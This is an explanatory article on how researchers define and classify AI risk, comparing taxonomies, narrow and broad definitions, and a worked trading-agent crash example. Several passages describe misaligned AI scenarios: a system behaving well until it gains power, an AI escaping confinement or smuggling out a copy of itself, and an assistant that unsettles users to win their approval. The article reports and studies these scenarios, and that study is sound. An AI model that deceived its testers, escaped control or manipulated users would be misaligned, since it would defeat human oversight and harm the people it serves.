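# What counts as AI risk: the sources researchers list and the pathways they leave out

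## What do "AI risk", "source" and "pathway" mean?

AI risk is the possibility of harm from the development, use or governance of artificial intelligence. People use the phrase for very different events. A bank supervisor may mean a trading program that loses money, a biosecurity specialist may mean a chatbot that helps someone build a weapon, and some computer scientists may mean human extinction caused by a system that nobody can switch off. Researchers disagree about what the term should cover, but they share much of their vocabulary. Most of it comes from risk management and safety engineering, older disciplines that deal with aircraft, reactors and medical devices.

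### Risk, harm, source and pathway

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define it in almost the same words in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) finds that ISO's definition covers unexpected good outcomes as well as bad ones. ISO's definition also focuses on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act focuses on people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that measures risk against its own objectives could therefore treat losing a contract as a greater risk than injuring someone outside the company.

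Harm is the loss or damage itself. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who write AI safety standards, defines it as a negative event or negative social development that causes a loss of value to people, property or the environment. Because the definition includes social developments, it covers harms that don't happen at a specific time, such as a slow loss of privacy across a population.

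A risk source is a condition or cause that can start or enable harm. ISO defines it as an element that "alone or in combination" has the potential to give rise to risk, and Gipiškis and colleagues infer that sources come before harms in the causal chain. A source can be a flaw in a model, something a person does or fails to do, or a safeguard that does not work as intended. Some standards use "hazard" for much the same thing, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that people writing about AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the words have distinct meanings in the fields they come from. Bengio and colleagues add the term "risk factor" for anything that makes a harm more likely or more severe, such as poor cybersecurity, which makes it easier for a criminal to obtain a model and misuse it.

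A risk pathway is the full chain of steps from one or more sources to a harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides such chains into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with advanced biological capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Medical researchers want the same capabilities, so the hazard can exist for years without hurting anyone. For harm to follow, a malicious person has to use them. Chin argues that warnings of catastrophe seldom set out these intermediate steps, so readers can't judge where the chain might break.

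*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes tracing a pathway forward from what a system knows and can do, or backward from the area of life that suffers the harm. Tracing forward shows what a known source might lead to, while tracing backward can turn up sources that nobody had listed.

Such lists are often taxonomies, which sort risks into categories by a stated rule. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts them by who or what is mainly responsible: people who use AI to do harm, an AI system that behaves in unintended ways, or a social system in which responsibility is spread across many actors. Other authors sort by timing, intent or the kind of damage, so the same risk is grouped with different risks from one taxonomy to another.

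### Catastrophic and existential risk

"Catastrophic" describes the severity of a risk, whatever its cause. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, but the threshold varies by author and law. Chin's examples are several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Grey and Segerie define it as harm that affects roughly 10 per cent of the world's population, now more than 800 million people, but leaves eventual recovery possible. An attack that killed five million people and affected no one else would therefore be catastrophic by Chin's definition but not by theirs.

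An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second half of that definition covers futures in which people survive, such as Grey and Segerie's example of a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Grey and Segerie treat existential risk as the step above catastrophic risk, whereas Chin counts it as a subset of catastrophic risk, so a figure for "catastrophic risk" may or may not include extinction. The main reason for keeping the terms apart is that survivors of a catastrophe can study what went wrong and build better safeguards, which is impossible after an existential catastrophe.

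### Four names for what goes wrong

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its designers or users did not intend. A system can follow its instructions exactly and still be misaligned if the instructions poorly describe what those people wanted.

Misuse means that people intentionally use AI to cause harm. The system may work exactly as designed, for example when a criminal uses a coding model to write malicious software.

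Structural risk arises from how AI changes incentives, competition and power, with no single person or system at fault. Bengio and colleagues call a very similar idea "systemic risk", a term that means something else in the EU AI Act.

Multi-agent risk arises from the interaction of several AI systems, even when each is safe alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of driving on the left or on the right. Either rule keeps drivers safe if everyone follows it, but they are not safe if some vehicles keep left and others keep right.

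### The trading agents

Real events rarely fit only one of these descriptions. Suppose several investment firms run AI trading agents, which are programs built around a large language model that read prices and news and place orders without human approval. Each firm wants to protect its clients from large losses, so its agent sells when the price drops and its position starts to lose money. The firms had planned long trials under rare market conditions, but one launched early and the others cut their trials short to keep up.

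A pension fund sells a large block of shares for ordinary reasons. The price slips, and one firm's agents sell. Their sales push the price lower, and the other firms' agents react as they would to any other fall. Within minutes the share has lost a tenth of its value, and savers whose agents sold near the bottom have lost money they will not get back when the price recovers. Every agent worked as designed, and the crash involved no break-in or intent to cause it.

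The harm is the savers' loss. The pathway to it starts with the early launch and continues through the shortened trials, the pension fund's sale and the round of mutual selling. It is less obvious what to call the source.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that AI trading agents which respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. In *Agents of change* (2026), she added that trading firms so far seemed to use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards logged the warning in an entry titled *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), because such trading "could plausibly lead to significant harm". In the terms above, the monitor recorded a source before any harm had followed from it.

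Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, have since simulated the step in which the agents react to falling prices. They first measured how three commercial language models trade a single position when the price moves. Then they had hundreds of simple agents with the same habits trade one stock in an artificial market. Each agent held 300 shares and made a trading decision every four minutes. On its own, a large sale made with no ill intent lowered the price by 2.6 per cent. With 300 agents that behaved like deepseek-v4-flash, the same sale caused a flash crash, defined as a fall of at least 5 per cent, in 94 per cent of runs. Agents that behaved like gpt-5.6-luna made no difference, because that model does not trade on price changes alone.

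The 94 per cent rate is somewhat uncertain. It ranged from 40 to 100 per cent when Wang and Saxena resampled the model's answers to allow for chance, and their market was about as deep as that for a thinly traded stock. The contrast between the models is more informative, because it suggests that whether ordinary selling becomes a crash can depend on which model the firms choose.

Now give the invented case to four readers and ask each for the source.

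An alignment researcher would attribute the crash to the agents' goals. Each agent protected one client's money, and no firm had instructed it to consider the market as a whole. On this view, the remedy is to change the agents' goals, and Breeden raises the possibility of including public policy goals among them. A critic could reply that the agents were not misaligned, because they did what their firms intended. Whether that is right depends on whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues allow the word to refer to the intentions of developers, users or society at large, and only the last of these clearly makes the crash a case of misalignment.

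A specialist in multi-agent systems blames the interaction between the firms' agents. Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its owner does not prevent conflict when the owners' interests diverge, and they note that developers build and test today's systems in isolation. On this reading, even twice as many solo trials would have taught the firms little, and they needed to test their agents against one another. The Bank of England is already experimenting with simulations of this kind to learn which features of an agent's design produce herding. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* describes how the same danger could arise without a fault at any single firm, because advanced trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions, which then amplify a shock.

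An economist would say the trouble began with the early launch. Bengio and colleagues use the term "race to the bottom" for competition that drives firms to lower their safety precautions step by step. No firm could finish its trials without falling behind rivals that skipped theirs, and firms would have faced the same pressure even with better objectives or joint simulations. The economist therefore wants a mandatory minimum testing period for all firms. Grey and Segerie would put the race under "risk amplifiers", which make every category of risk worse, so it is debatable whether the race counts as a source.

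A bank's risk officer asks why the model could trade without a hard limit. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a rule outside the model stopped each agent from trading after a 3 per cent loss, which kept 400 agents from deepening the fall. When they replaced this rule with a stop-loss, an automatic order to sell at the same threshold, the share price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each forced sale pushed other agents past their limits.

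All four readers can be right at once, since a risk source may act "in combination". But their remedies require action from different people: the model's developer, whoever can bring competing firms into a joint test, a legislator, and the firm's own engineers.

A reader who looks only for misuse finds no source of risk in the pension-fund crash. That reader would find one if a fraudster's fake headline started the selling instead of the pension fund. In that version, 300 of the simulated agents crash the market in every run, whichever of the three models they follow. Requiring a second source for each headline removed the agents' effect. The same requirement did nothing when the trigger was a fall in price, so a regulator who had diagnosed misuse would have adopted a safeguard that doesn't affect the pension-fund crash.

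### Why scope matters in practice

Scope is the decision about which harms, sources and pathways an assessment will consider. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places this decision at the start of the process because scope and the criteria for success together determine which impacts receive emphasis, whom the assessors consult and how much risk they will accept. Scope can change from one year to the next. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 assessment to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered. They did this to complement the work of other bodies that study those problems.

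The meaning of a "probability of doom", the informal name for someone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, also depends on scope. Suppose a forecaster gives 4 per cent to a misaligned system seizing power and a further 6 per cent to a gradual, permanent loss of human influence through economic competition. The forecaster may answer 4 per cent when asked about AI takeover, but will answer 10 per cent when asked about existential catastrophe from AI of any kind, without having changed any belief. Two people who quote the same number may also be thinking of different events.

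These boundaries also affect which research gets funded. Chin contrasts a proposal to make catastrophe from artificial superintelligence a major research priority with one that treats superintelligence as hypothetical and would fund work on narrower software first. In the trading case, a foundation that funds only work on misalignment would pay for better objectives but not for the joint simulation. Hammond and colleagues think the field has similarly neglected multi-agent risk, partly because multi-agent systems have been rare so far and partly because single agents already present many unsolved problems.

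In law, who has duties depends on the definition. The EU AI Act ties "systemic risk" to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It presumes such risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model, though a model can also qualify under other criteria. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase for risks that come from changes in behaviour, organisations and society, rather than directly from what a model can do. If the trading firms had built their agents on small models, the crash could be systemic in this second sense even though no model involved met the Act's computing threshold.

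## How wide should the definition of AI risk be?

Two people could agree on every fact about the pension-fund crash and still disagree about whether it counts as an AI risk. A financial regulator would say it does, but someone who keeps the term for threats to human survival would call it a market failure that happened to involve AI.

Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, recommend products and generate text, and Bender regards the grouping as part of a marketing pitch. If that is right, a single figure for "the risk from AI" combines the risks of unrelated technologies. This problem affects disputes about the scope of AI risk less, because they mostly concern general-purpose systems, such as large language models and their successors.

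### Where definitions differ

The most familiar way to limit the definition is by severity, and authors set the thresholds for catastrophic and existential risk far apart. A higher threshold also changes the kind of evidence available. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) point out that focusing on very large harms may require accepting more speculative ones.

Definitions also differ over what must cause the harm. Chin separates risks that come from people, from AI systems and from the two together, and distinguishes the failure of one system from problems that arise between several. A model can also do harm by performing a task well, such as designing a toxin, or by performing one badly, such as reading a medical scan.

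A definition that covers only harm from misaligned systems leaves out deliberate misuse, such as an attack with an AI-designed biological weapon, no matter how many people die.

People often confuse how fast a harm unfolds with when it happens. Prunkl and Whittlestone found that researchers' use of "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. An algorithm already in use could entrench an inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such combinations of present capabilities and distant effects because they fit neither label. On speed, Chin lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. A definition built around one decisive event would include only the sudden kind.

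Definitions also differ in whose harm they count. Existential risk concerns humanity, but *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) includes large-scale harm to animals and the creation of AI capable of suffering. People may also disagree about whether an outcome is harmful. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the possibility that people who agree today about which outcomes are good would choose futures that others consider catastrophic if they had much more power.

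The baseline is the world we compare an outcome with. If a chatbot gives a criminal dangerous instructions that any good library also holds, it adds little danger compared with a world without the chatbot. Researchers call that added danger "marginal risk". If we instead compare the outcome with a world in which people used AI as well as possible, a disease that AI could have cured but didn't starts to look like an AI harm.

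### Takeover by a misaligned system

On the narrow reading, AI risk is the risk that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe. AI Impacts, a research group, sets out the argument for this risk in steps. People build agents, meaning systems that pursue goals on their own, but don't work out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare. People build or select highly competent agents anyway, and these agents gain the power to achieve their goals. AI systems then control the future and direct it against human interests.

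AI Impacts lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, among those who have discussed this argument favourably. Their scenarios shaped the early debate. But the narrow reading covers less than Bostrom's book, which describes many scenarios, though readers tend to remember only one.

Critics question whether AI systems will tend to have goals that are bad for people, and whether greater competence will eventually outweigh every other form of power. The argument also seems to apply to corporations, which are more competent than any individual and pursue their own goals, so its defenders need to explain why corporations are not an existential risk too.

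Even within existential risk, AI systems pursuing their own goals are only one route to catastrophe. AI without such goals could also speed up the development of dangerous non-AI technologies and put them in more hands, or intensify competition until it produces an outcome that nobody wants.

### From any harm to any avoidable catastrophe

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a much wider boundary. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition covers bias, surveillance, misinformation and the concentration of wealth, as well as terrorism and rogue agents. They think that many safety researchers would accept it if they saw it, but that in practice these researchers often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini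 are therefore arguing about which concept the field should use, and only partly describing the one it uses now.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett took a different approach in a 2021 survey of AI safety and governance researchers. They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe had occurred due to AI. They defined this as a catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, and gave three examples. AI might cause the catastrophe directly. It might be a significant risk factor, without which there would have been no catastrophe. Or humanity might survive but fall permanently and drastically short of its potential because it uses AI poorly.

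This definition sets a high threshold for severity but allows a wide range of causes, including a misaligned system, a terrorist or a race between companies. Because it refers to humanity's decisions, it also covers disasters that no single company could have stopped but that all the companies could have prevented by holding back together.

Decisions not to build AI are a problem for the survey's definition. One reader imagined that nobody had developed artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with human-level abilities across most tasks, by 2050. A nuclear war that year causes an existential catastrophe, which an aligned system would have prevented. Under the survey's wording, this is a catastrophe due to AI, although no AI was involved. If the war kills everyone, it also fits none of the three examples.

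The survey researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases. They conceded that they did not know whether respondents had understood this and that the instructions should have made it clear. They guessed that most participants had not thought of the possibility and that it had probably not distorted the results meaningfully.

Another, more critical reader complained that the question combined the danger of too much AI with the danger of too little, so a high probability could be a reason either to halt AI research or to fund more of it. The authors answered that both dangers involve decisions humanity could have made differently, and that they wanted to learn which scenarios researchers found plausible, not which remedies they favoured.

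That answer is a better defence of the survey than of the definition. If a disaster counts as an AI risk because an AI could have prevented it, almost every existential risk counts once we imagine a capable enough AI. The definition could instead require that an AI system somebody actually built contributed to the harm. Misuse and races would still count, but the third example would become doubtful, because a civilisation that wastes a useful technology has missed a benefit, and it is debatable whether the technology has harmed it.

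### The case for narrowness

A narrow definition focuses limited effort on the risks with the highest stakes. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, which said that, other things being equal, it was more interested in developments "that would affect more people and more deeply". A narrow definition may also make the work more tractable. Researchers concerned about AI takeover can work on a technical problem, how to give capable agents acceptable goals, whereas no single research programme could address every harm from AI.

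A narrow definition also makes probabilities easier to compare, since forecasters are more likely to have the same event in mind. But their estimates may still be poorly founded. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that forecasters have neither a useful set of similar past events nor a precise model from which to estimate AI risk. They rely instead on personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

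Focus and tractability can also favour a very different narrow definition. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues for addressing more urgent harms first, especially as researchers face tighter resources. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, whom Prunkl and Whittlestone quote, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and asked how anyone could work productively on that problem before people had set foot on the planet.

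### The case for breadth

The main argument for a broad definition is that small and large harms often share causes. Developers do not fully understand how their models turn inputs into outputs, which makes both discrimination and deception hard to detect. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that testing a model's behaviour may not be enough in either case, because how the model reached its answer can be what matters. Methods for examining the model's internal workings would help with both.

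Some of these harms are also happening now, so researchers can study them directly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge each project on its merits. They do not conclude that every harm deserves equal effort, and preventing extinction could still come first. On this view, the definition only determines which projects people compare.

Advocates of a narrow definition can find a good reply in the same paper. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stress that a field's boundaries affect who counts as an expert, who collaborates with whom and whose concerns reach policymakers. If labels have that much influence, widening one could draw money and attention away from extinction risk before anyone has compared the merits of each concern.

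A broad definition can still reveal pathways that span the usual categories. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, warns against treating AI fears as rival scenarios, because variants of many of them could happen at once. Someone who studies only takeover, or only misinformation, could miss what happens when a society faces both.

### Two fields that seldom meet

If the two kinds of harm share causes, we might expect the researchers who study them to read each other's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for signs of this in 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers from AI safety. The safety papers included peer-reviewed work and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored papers from 1 to 4 on how directly they engaged with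 the other field, and separately on how far they integrated the two fields' ideas.

Papers with low scores on both made up 95.4 per cent of the total. The remaining 163 fell into three groups:

- 72 brought in both fields' concerns without engaging with the other field's positions;
- 59 engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with their own;
- 32 confronted the other field and rejected its framing.

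Confrontation was more common in ethics papers (1.48 per cent) than in safety papers (0.34 per cent). Three quarters of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers never referred to the other field.

These figures are stronger evidence of silence than of hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but a paper about a narrow technical bug would get the same low scores even if its author wasn't refusing to address anything. The sizes of the small groups are also approximate. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 only after they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores.

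Both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Papers that engage with the other field often do so on the question of whose values an AI system should follow, but much less often on engineering. About a fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness and resistance to attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers did. Only six of the 163 papers considered whether systems that are safe individually are also safe together, the problem behind the pension-fund crash.

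### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that discussing existential risk does damage by drawing attention away from existing harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on risk assessment, disagrees with a *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on the public in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news items about existential threats from AI, others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the writing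 style would be the same across topics.

The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and showed no reliable change in the third. Participants in every group of the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

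One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found no such effect.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But the critics also worry about research budgets, legislators' time and years of news coverage, which an experiment with five headlines cannot measure.

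### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor count a wide range of harms as AI risks but reverse the usual order of importance. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people and institutions kept control. If AI follows that course, they argue, entrenched discrimination, inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than catastrophic misalignment. These harms arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor consider them extremely serious but unlikely to be existential, so they do not go as far as theories of accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up to a catastrophe.

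They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before later measurements resolved the uncertainty. By contrast, more observation is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty about nuclear war. They suspect that the misalignment risk may turn out to be zero because organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would never be allowed to run a factory.

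A system that behaved well until it had gained power would pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem that developers can address with better detection and several layers of defence. AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects treating speculative risks as a separate category with lower priority. The asteroid arguably supports that objection, since a 2 per cent chance was reason enough to keep measuring. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research to reduce the uncertainty, so the practical dispute is about what to do in the meantime. Limits on who may have powerful models could help contain a superintelligence, but they would also concentrate power in fewer companies. A regulator with a narrow definition of AI risk would consider only one of these effects.

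*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. This makes sense as advice about where to intervene, but it would be too narrow as a definition. Training a model uses energy and can involve poor conditions for the workers who prepare the data. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count both as harms from AI, even if nobody releases the model.

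Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have since made it more explicit that this case for looking beyond misalignment does not depend on AI progress slowing down. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* has a chart that groups people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as regulation and organisational inertia, that slow its effects. Kapoor and colleagues want more work from people who take both seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, so they treat alignment as one part of a broad set of defences. They call resilience, a society's ability to withstand and adapt to shocks, the most neglected part.

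### Three definitions applied to five cases

The last column adapts Harding and Kirk-Giannini's boundary for a research field into a definition of risk.

| Case | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | Existential catastrophe avoidable through different decisions about AI | Any harm from developing or deploying AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system permanently takes control from humanity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
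| Terrorists use AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone | No: the system did what its users wanted | Yes, if better safeguards would have stopped them | Yes |
| Trading agents turn a pension fund's sale into a crash | No | No: humanity recovers | Yes |
| AI lets farms keep more animals in worse conditions | No | No | Only if harm to animals counts |
| A nuclear war ends civilisation, and an AI that nobody built would have prevented it | No | Yes | No: no AI system contributed |

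## How do researchers sort the sources of risk?

Researchers who agree on how broadly to define AI risk still have to decide how to sort the risks it includes. Some sort them by when a system became dangerous or how capable it was, and others by who was accountable or what kind of remedy would help. The choice matters because a source with its own heading in one scheme may get a single sentence in another.

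### When a system becomes dangerous, and why

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) was an early attempt to classify the sources of risk systematically. It sorts them by when a system becomes dangerous, before or after people deploy it, and by what causes the danger. The cause can be external (a deliberate act, a mistake or the environment) or a change the system makes to itself. Combining the two stages with the four causes gives a grid of eight cells. The examples below are Yampolskiy's.

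| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | An army builds a killer robot | Designers give a system goals that disregard human safety | Someone extracts an AI from an alien radio signal | A system that improves itself starts to pursue its own goals |
| After deployment | A hacker flips a plus to a minus, and a system meant to cure cancer maximises it | A system mishears a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept a system friendly | A system passes every test for years, then takes over |

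The grid gives deliberate harm a prominent place. Most safety research at the time dealt with poor design, but Yampolskiy thought malevolent design was more important, because a malicious designer can also build in every other kind of fault. The rows are useful too, because a test before release cannot catch what a hacker changes afterwards.

Yampolskiy concedes that most problems fit several cells and that he put each one where it was most likely to occur. A more serious limitation is that every cell describes how one system went wrong, so a race between companies appears only through the faulty systems it produces. He gives one sentence to the idea that AIs that are safe individually may be dangerous as a group, and he puts it in the cell for self-improving systems after deployment.

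### How capable the AI is, and who acts

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) replaces the two stages with eight levels of capability. They run from today's narrow AI, which handles particular tasks, through "young" AI slightly above human level, to mature AI that controls the Earth or spreads through the galaxy. The paper also sorts risks by whose agency leads to the catastrophe. Three categories cover people who make errors, people who want to kill, and people who accept a small chance of disaster in pursuit of profit. Others cover the AI itself, the interaction of many agents, and cases with no agent.

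The level of capability gives a rough idea of how long people have to prepare, and the column shows whom to watch. For example, programmers and operators are responsible for errors, while reckless bets are more likely to come from the owners of large AI companies.

Turchin and Denkenberger say that the exercise turned up neglected risks, including computer viruses that have some narrow AI, and a mature AI that stops working because of a technical or philosophical problem. They also describe "orphaned" risks, which earlier writers mentioned but current ones ignore. They blame this neglect on fashion and on conflict between groups of researchers.

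Only about a third of the grid's 80 cells contain an example. Some of the blanks are surely impossible combinations, but others look like oversights. One row covers a "jailed" AI that has rebelled but not yet escaped, and its only entry is an AI that causes a catastrophe to get out. The row's cell for human error is empty, although a careless guard could also let the system out.

Other omissions were deliberate. Turchin and Denkenberger considered only human extinction and the end of civilisation, so they excluded astronomical suffering and the distortion of human values. They also withheld some scenarios that might give terrorists ideas. They thought some of the most serious risks were probably missing from their list as well.

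### Who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, object that Yampolskiy's scheme assumes a system's creators share one intention. When several systems with different purposes interact, there may be no such intention to refer to. Their alternative is a decision tree. It starts from the condition that AI technology has brought about harm on the scale of a whole society, and continues with five questions about the technology's creators:

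1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating it? If not, the harm belongs under *diffusion of responsibility*.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the impact was *bigger than expected*. In one of the paper's stories, a company generates hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the impact was *worse than expected*. An email assistant gets more approval when it makes its users nervous, and over some years much of the population becomes distrustful.
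4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, this is *wilful indifference*, as when a company keeps a profitable product unchanged despite its employees' warnings.
5. Were they primarily acting for a state? If not, this is *criminal weaponisation*, and if so, *state weaponisation*.

The method comes from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from the failure they want to avoid and check that the branches at each step cover every possibility. Because each question has a yes or no answer, every societal-scale harm from AI falls under one of the six headings. Critch and Russell point out that covering every case is not enough to make a tree useful, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also do that.

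Their tree is most useful for harms without a culprit, which its first question separates out. One real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and the US stock market lost more than a trillion dollars in value within minutes. The "production web" is an invented example, in which fully automated companies trade mostly with one another and gradually use up the farmland and water that people need.

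But no further questions apply once a harm has no single accountable group. If ten laboratories jointly create a dangerous technology, the harm falls under "diffusion of responsibility" whether all ten foresaw the danger or none did, even though the first case might call for penalties and the second for research.

The focus on creators causes another difficulty. Under criminal weaponisation, Critch and Russell mention delivery-drone software that someone repurposes so that the drones carry explosives. The software's makers meant no harm, so their answers would place the case under a different heading unless the criminals who modify the software count as its creators.

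### Sources and the things that make them worse

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, use four categories:

- malicious use;
- an AI race, in which competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems;
- organisational risks, meaning accidents in the complex organisations that develop AI;
- rogue AIs, which people fail to control.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the causes as intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal. These categories closely match Yampolskiy's four columns without the timing, but "environment" means something different. Yampolskiy used it for cosmic rays and alien signals, which he considered unlikely, while Hendrycks and colleagues use it for competitive pressure, one of their main concerns.

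The organisational category covers problems that a study of the model alone would miss, such as weak security or managers who suppress employees' concerns. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such failures to Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and recommend audits and a better safety culture. One source of risk can also lead to another. A company in a race may cut its security budget, which lets a thief steal a model and use it in an attack. Someone who classifies the attack as malicious use could easily overlook the budget cut.

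Grey and Segerie treat accidents, indifference and races as amplifiers, meaning that they worsen other sources of risk. Another scheme counts an accident at a laboratory as a source in its own right, and Critch and Russell's tree gives indifference its own heading.

*Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (Clarke, 2022), by one of the researchers behind the 2021 survey, makes a similar distinction for existential risk. The most discussed source is misaligned AI that seeks power and causes the catastrophe itself. AI can also worsen other sources, for example by helping someone design a pathogen or letting a small group rule permanently. It can also worsen "risk factors" such as conflict and the loss of trusted information, which leave humanity less able to deal with other dangers. A separate branch covers powerful AI systems that pursue their goals by threatening to create digital people who suffer.

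Clarke's scheme classifies a war as a source of risk if it causes extinction or permanent collapse, and as a risk factor if it is less severe, so classifying a future war requires predicting its outcome. One reader proposed classifying all dangerous technologies as risk factors. Clarke, who had called the scheme a "quick attempt", kept them as sources but agreed that the boundary was fuzzy.

### Two divisions now in use

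In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues sort risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse covers crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions occur when systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways, from unreliable answers to a complete loss of control. The systemic risks they examine are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

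Bengio and colleagues state that these categories, which cover only general-purpose AI, are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. They focus on frontier risks partly because scientists understand these least, which makes it hardest for policymakers to avoid acting too early or too late. They add that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe. Omitting a risk doesn't imply that it is negligible either, so the list is a poor guide to which risks matter most.

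A chatbot that invents a fact and a system that nobody can bring back under control are both malfunctions in this scheme. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, separates them. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, group pathways to harm by the measures that would prevent them:

- **Misuse:** a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
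- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing it. For instance, an agent that runs a power grid overloads a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or systems, and changing just one of them would not have prevented it.

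Shah and colleagues say that these areas of risk are "not a categorization", because they overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle a copy of it out of the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

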